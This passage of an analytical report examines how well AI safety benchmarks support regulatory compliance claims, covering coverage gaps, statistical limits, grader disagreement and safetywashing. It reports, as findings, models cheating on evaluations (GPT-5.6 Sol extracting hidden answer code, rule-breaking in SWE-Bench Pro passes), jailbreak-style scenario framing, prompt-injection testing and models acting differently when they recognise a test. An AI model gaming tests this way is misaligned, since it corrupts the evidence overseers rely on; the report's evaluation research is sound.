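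None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. The researchers argue that this result would hold even if the classifier made a fair number of mistakes. Their validation provides little support for this, because a sample of 597 questions would probably contain no examples of such rare categories and so could not show how well Gemini recognises them. The result is still believable, because 59% of the questions in the six benchmarks come from MMLU, which has exam questions on subjects such as chemistry and law, and another 30% come from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Questions of these kinds are unlikely to test whether a model can, for example, copy itself to another computer.

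The MMLU figure also appears to include questions that developers don't use for testing. The standard MMLU dataset has 15,858 questions written for the exam and 99,842 "auxiliary training" questions from other sources, which add up to exactly 115,700, the number in the paper. Prandi and colleagues do not say which parts they used, but if they included the training questions, about half of their corpus is not used to calculate the MMLU scores that companies publish. This would distort the percentages but not undermine the finding that the three capabilities are missing.

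Choosing different benchmarks could have changed the results more. The researchers surveyed the public documents of five large developers and chose mainly from the benchmarks they found, excluding tests of coding and mathematics as less relevant to safety. Their survey also lists SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it is not among the six benchmarks they chose. Without tests of biological risk, a corpus cannot show how well developers measure that risk.

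Prandi and colleagues say that their corpus is not exhaustive and that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. They fairly object that confidential tests do not give the public standardised evidence. Their results show that a developer could not demonstrate compliance with the Code using these six benchmarks alone. But the results do not support the paper's broader claim that no established methods exist for detecting these capabilities, because the researchers did not examine the tests designed to detect them.

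### How the form of a test changes the score

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a more relevant set of benchmarks. Its EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, released in September 2026, tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers matched each benchmark to specific harms, and those harms to the Code's four main risks.

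The index includes several tests of dangerous behaviour or knowledge. HarmBench tests how models respond to requests for help with chemical or biological attacks, AgentHarm does the same for cybercrime and fraud, and WMDP tests knowledge relevant to building weapons. The first two date from 2024, so public tests in these areas already existed when Prandi and colleagues found so few relevant questions.

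Loss of control is still poorly covered. The index measures it with a single benchmark, which gives models multiple-choice questions about whether they want power, resources or survival. A model's answers are weak evidence of what it would do, and they don't show whether it can evade oversight or copy itself. The gap Prandi and colleagues found for weapons and cyberattacks was therefore partly a result of the benchmarks they chose, but the gap for loss of control remains in this newer collection.

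Each model received the items in three forms:

- **Original.** The published wording. These results do not count towards the final score, because the models may have seen the items in training.
- **Reworded.** Four variations: a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, a different framing of the request, and a follow-up asking the model to reconsider its answer.
- **Agentic.** A simulated workplace with instructions for the model, background documents and a version of the request that fits the situation.

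The researchers then combined the reworded and agentic results in two ways. The average weights the two forms equally. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result across all variations. The table shows six of the models, with scores rounded to whole numbers. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
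| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 85 | 91 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 79 | 66 | 72 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 69 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 16 |

Rewording the items changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points. The agentic scenarios had a much larger effect, with seven models scoring higher than on the original items and eleven scoring lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by more than 20 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 8. A regulator looking only at the original items would have seen a gap of about 8 points between these two models, but the gap in the agentic scenarios was almost 37.

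The paper gives an example in which Llama 4 Maverick refused a direct request to create an AI system for propaganda against feminist movements. When the request came from a fictional political consultancy, the model described how to build the system. But the scenario's instructions also told the model to work without ethical constraints. The researchers had told the language model that wrote the scenarios to leave out rules of conduct, but it included this one. Some of the change in scores may therefore come from instructions like this rather than from a more realistic setting.

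The researchers also asked a person to check 96 modified items without knowing how they had been produced. The checker judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the original. For harmful manipulation, the share was only half of the sampled paraphrases and half of the sampled changes of register, although each of these two figures is based on just eight items.

Switching from the average to the worst-case score lowered the models' results by 14 to 37 points and changed their ranking. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had nearly identical averages, but Llama's worst-case score was 14 points lower.

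Some of this drop would occur even if a model had no particular weakness. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, at random, to each of five versions of every item. Its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score would be about 59, because it would answer all five versions of an item safely only about 59% of the time. Grading errors lower the worst-case score in the same way. Even so, the worst-case score is a closer measure of compliance with an absolute prohibition than the average is.

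The choice of benchmark also affects the result. HarmBench and SOSBench both contain requests for help with dangerous weapons or materials, and together they determine a company's score for weapons risk. In the worst-case results, Google's models scored 97 on HarmBench and 25 on SOSBench. If Google reported only the first score and a critic only the second, their readers would form opposite impressions of the same models.

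Users of the index can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it, on the grounds that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The formula is:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here, *s* is the model's safety score, *c* is its score on an index of general capability, and *w* is the weight given to capability, from 0 to 1. Suppose one model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 50, and a less capable, less safe model has *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. The first model leads by 80 to 50 if *w* is 0, but both score about 63 if *w* is 0.5. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies the weight, so the ranking depends partly on the user's judgement.

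Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not certify models as safe or compliant, but readers may not understand this. In a survey of 21 people who tried the index, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, and only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. A regulator or customer who sees a B+ for "loss of control" might not realise that the grade comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions.

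### Checking documents for compliance

Many legal duties concern a developer's procedures, such as keeping records or arranging human oversight. Questioning a model can't show whether a company has done these things, so an assessor has to read its documents. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, this is estimated to take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do some of this work.

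Companies rarely publish the technical documents they prepare for compliance assessments, so the researchers created 120 fictional extracts. They used GPT-4.1 mini to invent high-risk systems for eight purposes, including hiring, exam supervision and credit scoring. For each system, the model generated a plan for whether and how the system would break a particular article of the Act, then wrote an extract to match. The extracts cover five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. About a third of the extracts were intended to comply.

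Six people with legal training, ranging from students to qualified lawyers, assessed the extracts. Three of them rated each extract's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They generally found the extracts plausible but often disagreed about compliance. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. Overall agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers consider this too low for strong conclusions.

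Ten language models then rated the same extracts, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median human rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Its rating was within one point of the median for all but 7 of the 120 extracts. The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624 and was too lenient. It gave a higher rating than the human median for 54% of the extracts and a lower one for less than 2%. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its bias decreased but its ratings became less accurate overall.

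These results suggest that a good language model could help an assessor decide which documents need closer attention, but they don't show that it could replace the assessor. The answers counted as correct are the median opinions of three people who often disagreed, not decisions by a court or regulator. Real documents may also be harder to assess, because each test extract covers a single article and a language model planned the violations in advance. An assessor of a real product would have to combine evidence from many documents and notice what was missing.

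Marino and colleagues used documents as the only source of evidence to keep the test simple, although real assessors may also examine source code and interview staff. An assessment based only on documents, whether by a person or a language model, depends on the documents being accurate. If a company claims that a human reviews every rejected job application when nobody does, a well-written description could still earn a 5.

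## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish

Even if a benchmark measures exactly what a rule requires, its score comes from a limited number of prompts and one way of marking the replies. Simple arithmetic shows how much these limit what the score can prove.

### A pass mark of 95%

China's standard for generative AI sets pass marks for models. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, and a regulator checks this with 300 prompts. A model that refuses 285 of them just passes, with a score of 95%. Its true refusal rate, over the whole population of requests that the prompts came from, may be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%.

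This interval uses the Wilson method. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, uses the same method because the usual approximation works poorly for small samples, and the Wilson interval remains stable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The table shows how often models with different true refusal rates would pass. In the last column, the developer can take the test up to five times, with 300 new prompts each time and no change to the model.

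| True refusal rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 93% | 10% | 42% |
| 95% | 57% | 98% |
| 96% | 85% | More than 99% |

A model that refuses 90% of requests almost always fails the test. A model that refuses 93% also breaks the rule, but it has about a one in ten chance of passing, or about four in ten of passing at least once if the developer gets five attempts. A regulator who sees only the successful attempt cannot know about the others. A model that refuses 96% complies with the rule but still fails the test about 15% of the time.

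The regulator could raise the pass mark to 292 refusals out of 300. A model with a true rate of 95% would then pass only about 3% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence that the model meets the rule. But a model with a true rate of 96%, which also meets the rule, would fail about 85% of the time. Using more prompts reduces both kinds of error. With 3,000 prompts, a score of 95% has an interval of about 94% to 96%.

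### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that the prompts were drawn independently and at random from a larger population of requests. Miller (2024) makes the same sampling assumption about benchmark questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it lets a tester estimate the ability behind the score. Without that assumption, the score describes only the prompts in the test.

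NIST calls these two readings of a score benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions. If a developer claims only that its model refused 285 of these 300 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, although the replies may vary from run to run. A claim about harmful requests in general concerns generalized accuracy and needs a wider margin of error. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a statistical model could quantify this margin more efficiently than the usual method of averaging scores.

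Real test prompts are rarely independent. The 300 prompts might consist of 30 templates with ten variations each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the other nine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* measures the similarity of results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the interval for a score of 95% widens to about 90% to 97%. The effect can be much larger. Miller calculated the standard error, which determines the interval's width, for several benchmarks with related questions. Accounting for the groups tripled it on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage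 of text.

Developers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt of about 1.2%, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

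### When the model never fails

A model that refuses all 300 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for ruling out a failure rate. A perfect score is much weaker evidence against rarer failures. The table shows how often a 300-prompt test would miss them completely and how many prompts, by Kaur's calculation, a tester would need to reduce that chance to 5%.

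| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Tests of this size can show that a model rarely produces insults or stereotypes, for which a failure rate of 1% may be low enough. They are too small to show that a model helps with biological weapons rarely enough, since one failure in 100,000 requests could matter. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

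Comparing two models takes even more prompts. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur puts the chance of detecting that difference at 23%. A developer who reports that an update made no measurable difference to safety may have used too few prompts to detect one.

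### Test prompts and real requests

More prompts would not help if they differed from the requests people actually send. Benchmark designers choose prompts to cover a list of harms or to be difficult, so the prompts are not a random sample of real use. A model could refuse all 300 and still answer every harmful request written as a poem, if none of the prompts was a poem. The confidence interval doesn't cover this possibility, because it accounts only for chance in drawing the prompts.

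Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but 0.06 against the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most people ask chatbots for ordinary help. As Kaur points out, the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to cause harm, and no large public collection of such requests appears to exist.

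Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose adjusting benchmark scores for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by the share of all messages that make such requests gives an estimate of how often, across all messages, the model answers a harmful request. Yu and colleagues apply this formula to the AIR-Bench scores of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real interactions with chatbots.

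The last two rows of their published table do not follow from the formula. The table gives violence and extremism a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 0.0115, but the formula gives 0.0015. For sexual content, it gives a refusal rate of 0.848 and a result of 0.0012, but the formula gives 0.0090. The two categories' refusal rates and results appear to have changed places. Swapping them back makes both rows correct, and the paper's own appendix has them that way round. The corrected figures are:

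| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Requests answered per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The paper's main text lists violence and extremism as the category with the highest estimated frequency, but the correct category is sexual content. The general point still holds, because the four refusal rates look fairly similar while the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

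The formula assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on test prompts in the same category. AIR-Bench includes prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, so the real failure rate could be lower. It could also be higher if users try methods the benchmark leaves out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and present their results as illustrations, not precise estimates.

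Frequency also leaves out severity. Eleven replies that encourage self-harm could do more damage than 11,500 sexual stories. Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright violations might cost a company whose chatbot has about 1,000 daily users. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and the typical damages, and get roughly $10,000 a year. Some of these inputs are very rough. For instance, they estimate the chance of a lawsuit by dividing the number of US copyright cases by the number of takedown notices, most of which presumably have nothing to do with chatbots.

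Estimates of total harm can also measure something other than compliance. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of users and Claude 3%. The difference in estimated harm could help a regulator decide which company to investigate first, but it doesn't show that one model follows a rule better than the other.

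### What existing benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, and only two search for entirely unforeseen ones. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

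This narrow focus suits a usage policy that lists prohibited outputs better than it suits the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires developers to look for unexpected behaviour.

The review found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. In the 300-prompt example, 15 failures could be 15 mild insults or 15 usable bomb recipes, and the score would be 95% either way. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test only single messages, so they don't measure what a model does when a user persists.

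*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, 165 of them only in English. It lists the code repositories of 137 benchmarks and the datasets of 96 as "stale", which suggests that their makers have stopped maintaining many of them. A fixed test doesn't need constant updates, and keeping it unchanged makes results easier to compare over time. But if nobody maintains it, mistakes in its answers or grading code stay uncorrected, and it won't include newer kinds of attack.

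Solanke also found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether the model kept forbidden information secret, while another's is a weighted measure of safety in medicine. A high refusal rate is good on benchmarks that count refusals of harmful requests, but bad on those that count refusals of harmless ones. Solanke gives examples rather than a full count, but they show why a rule requiring "a safety score of at least 90" would mean little unless it named the benchmark and the version.

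*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a wider review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 110 studies that criticise AI benchmarks, including tests of capability. It found that many benchmarks lack construct validity because their makers never clearly define what they are measuring. Four well-known tests of bias, for instance, left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified. A system can also succeed for the wrong reason. One program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting the drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

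The review also describes how incentives affect scores. Companies use benchmark results to attract customers and investors, and careful testing can delay a release or reveal weaknesses. Developers can choose the prompts, settings and results that make their model look best, and outsiders often lack the information to check. One study in the review found that only four of 24 prominent benchmarks came with scripts for replicating their results. Another found that the developers of only nine out of 30 models had reported whether test items overlapped with the models' training data.

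Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot currently provide the assurances that policymakers want, either alone or as the main source of evidence. They searched for criticism of benchmarks and left out most papers that introduce or use them, so their review can't show how common each problem is. But their conclusion doesn't depend on most benchmarks being bad, because a regulator deciding whether to accept a particular score needs to know whether that benchmark has these problems, and the developer often hasn't published enough to tell.

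Even a good benchmark can become less useful over time. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) present an economic model in which a test question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, and less useful if developers or AI models have already seen it. As AI models improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and experts have to write harder ones at increasing cost. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will spend too little on this work because much of the benefit goes to others. This conclusion follows from their model's assumptions rather than from observation.

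Their account fits tests of dangerous capability better than tests of refusals. A refusal benchmark that every model passes can't rank them, but it may still show that they all meet a minimum standard, just as every new car should pass a brake test. Contamination is the more serious problem for such a benchmark.

### How a scoring rule can decide the result

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different estimates of the model's 50% time horizon from the same runs. The 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

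GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
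|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit for the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. The test also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more.

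Each way of counting measures something different. If the aim is to measure whether the model can do the work as instructed, cheating should count as failure. But a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability. The highest figure probably overstates it, because finding a hidden answer can be much easier than doing the work. If a law or a company's safety framework set a limit of 40 hours, the model would be below it under one scoring rule and far above it under another, so the law or framework would have to specify in advance how to count cheating.

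METR still reached a conclusion from other evidence, namely benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

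Other tests have similar problems. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined whether models had earned their apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the rules in 71 of 104 apparent passes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 39 of 52. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 apparent passes, although that result is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 4%. By final score alone, all of these tasks would have counted as successes.

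### Failing proves more than passing

An imperfect test can still reveal a violation, which is the best reason to use benchmarks in enforcement. If a company's policy states that its assistant never gives instructions for building weapons, one reply that contains such instructions disproves the claim, even if the test covered only English or used prompts unlike most real requests. METR's evaluation did not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did show that the model cheats.

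Failures are also easier to check than passes. An investigator can read the reply, confirm that its instructions would work and repeat the prompt on the public product. This check is necessary because graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, a model that refused all 300 prompts would still have about a 95% chance of at least one apparent failure. A person can review a few flagged replies in an afternoon. To confirm a pass, they would have to read every reply the grader did not flag, and they still would not know how the model handles requests outside the test.

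How much a failure proves depends on the rule. Under an absolute prohibition, one confirmed failure is enough to prove a violation. If a rule allows up to 5% of replies to fail, even a score below 95% may not prove one. A model that refuses 280 of 300 prompts scores 93%, but its confidence interval runs from about 90% to 96%, so its true rate could still be above 95%. Where the law requires reasonable safeguards, as the EU's ban on abusive intimate imagery does, a single failure does not prove that the safeguards are inadequate.

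Kaur argues that a perfect score can sometimes be stronger evidence than a single failure. In the paper's main example, a tester uses 520 prompts to decide whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A perfect score multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14, while a single failure multiplies them by about seven. Both results point towards the lower rate because a model that failed 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 prompts. The example shows that a benchmark can provide good evidence about a fairly common failure, but it doesn't weaken the case that one failure disproves a claim that the model never fails.

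Testers can make a pass more convincing by showing that their method finds failures when they exist. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of models known to be unsafe and only 10% of models known to be safe. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe become nine times as high. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. An attack that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or unsafe, provides much less information when it fails.

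A developer can measure how often its tests detect a dangerous ability by running them on a model known to have it. Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rates. Even a high rate could be misleading if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

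## Experiments on whether benchmark scores track safety

A benchmark score is good evidence of compliance only if it changes when the model's behaviour changes and otherwise stays the same. Researchers can check this by varying the model, the prompts or the grader and seeing how the score responds.

### Benchmarks that followed capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything that tests of general ability do not. If a benchmark measures only general ability, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

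They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

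Each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. The single number calculated from them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measures little that capability tests don't. The table shows some of the results, with a positive figure meaning that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

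| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Not giving harmful help | −0.31 |
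| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included QuALITY, a reading test, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise very capable AI, but few companies would cite it to show that their chatbot refuses harmful requests. On the three jailbreak tests in the study, more capable models did slightly worse. The study's conclusion about capability therefore undermines benchmarks that test knowledge or helpfulness under the name of safety, but has much less bearing on refusal tests.

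Even within that class, the correlation matters only for some claims. If a law requires a hiring tool to be accurate, a developer can comply by using a more capable model. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer cites the score as evidence of something other than capability, such as a lower willingness to cause harm. BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, includes questions whose text gives the answer, as a check on the ambiguous ones. Results on these clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported them as a safety measure.

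The choice of metric can create the same problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, root mean squared calibration error, correlated at only 0.20 on the same questions. Writing new or secret questions would not fix this, since a more capable model would do better on those too.

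### Later studies of capability and safety

Later studies of newer models found no consistent relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a weak correlation between models' propensity for dangerous actions and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the highest propensities for dangerous actions. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated, but its propensity was much lower than that of most models rated above it.

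*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, better results on general-knowledge questions correlated with lower attack success rates (−0.47). When the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation shrank to −0.03. So if a model knows more in German than its overall level would suggest, a tester can infer almost nothing about whether it is also harder to attack in German. This adjustment removes the differences between models, which are what Ren and colleagues measured, so the two results do not conflict.

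Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered most of the models:

- **R-Judge** asks a model to decide whether records of other agents' actions are safe or unsafe.
- **InjecAgent** checks whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the information its tools return.
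- **AgentHarm** measures how much of a harmful task a model completes.

On R-Judge, the correlation with capability depended on which score was used. The models' accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their general knowledge, while the share of safe records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16.

R-Judge's main score also has a more basic fault, which is that a program can outscore some models by always answering "unsafe". The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so the program gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. This fault is specific to R-Judge's use of F1. Averaging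 a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records would fix it, because the program would then get 0.5, the same as guessing.

The three benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best result on AgentHarm but identified only 4% of safe records on R-Judge, the worst of any model. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests cover different behaviours, so the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a good score on one test can't replace a good score on another.

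AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can make a weak model look well behaved. Llama 3.1 8B was among the least capable of the 18 models, so its good result may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. A lack of capability could therefore raise the safety score, the reverse of safetywashing.

The study also contains evidence in favour of benchmarks. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests use graders from OpenAI. Still, two differently built tests of whether models help with harmful requests gave broadly similar rankings, as expected if both measure the same thing.

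Studies with few models can easily mislead. Across the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

### Replies that graders cannot classify

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Shaik, Li and Luo focused on the grader. They tested 26 small language models, the kind that can run on a phone or a cheap computer, on AIR-Bench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench, Simple Safety Tests and BBQ. Automated graders scored 715,312 replies on the first four benchmarks as harmful (0), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1). BBQ is multiple-choice, so it did not need a grader.

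Small models often gave replies that were neither harmful nor a clear refusal, such as irrelevant or meaningless text. Two models' results on AIR-Bench show what this does to an average:

| | OPT-125M | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 11% | 47% |
| Ambiguous replies | 81% | 8% |
| Safe replies | 8% | 44% |
| Score if ambiguous counts as half safe | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Score if ambiguous counts as safe | 0.89 | 0.53 |
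| Score if ambiguous counts as harmful | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The two models' usual scores are almost equal, although one mostly produced unclassifiable text and the other gave harmful help nearly half the time. OPT-125M can look far safer or far less safe, depending only on how the tester treats ambiguous replies. On HarmBench, changing how these replies were treated moved a model by an average of 7.4 places in a ranking of 16.

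Shaik and colleagues trained a program to predict the ambiguous labels from features of the prompts, replies and models. On AIR-Bench replies from six models that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ambiguous labels were more common when replies were less fluent or less relevant to the prompt. The benchmark therefore partly measured whether a model could write a comprehensible answer.

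The researchers also had two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the same 6,400 HarmBench replies. The graders agreed on 75% of them. GPT-4o labelled 432 replies as harmful (6.8%) and Llama labelled 997 (15.6%). If a rule allowed up to 10% of replies to be harmful, the tested models as a group would pass with GPT-4o as the grader and fail with Llama.

Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously harmful requests, produced few ambiguous labels, and the models' rankings barely changed when those labels were treated differently. Shaik and colleagues regard it as the more stable test. But on 11% of the replies to its requests, one grader called the reply harmful and the other called it safe, compared with 4% on HarmBench. For a developer trying to prove that a model never gives harmful help, these contradictions matter more than a change in ranking.

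No person checked the labels, so these figures measure how often the graders disagreed, not how often they were wrong. SALAD-Bench normally has no ambiguous category, and the researchers created one by setting separate cut-off points for each model, which makes its results harder to compare. Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous replies on AIR-Bench, so the study is mainly evidence against testing small models with benchmarks designed for large ones. New or hidden prompts would not fix this problem unless they were also simpler.

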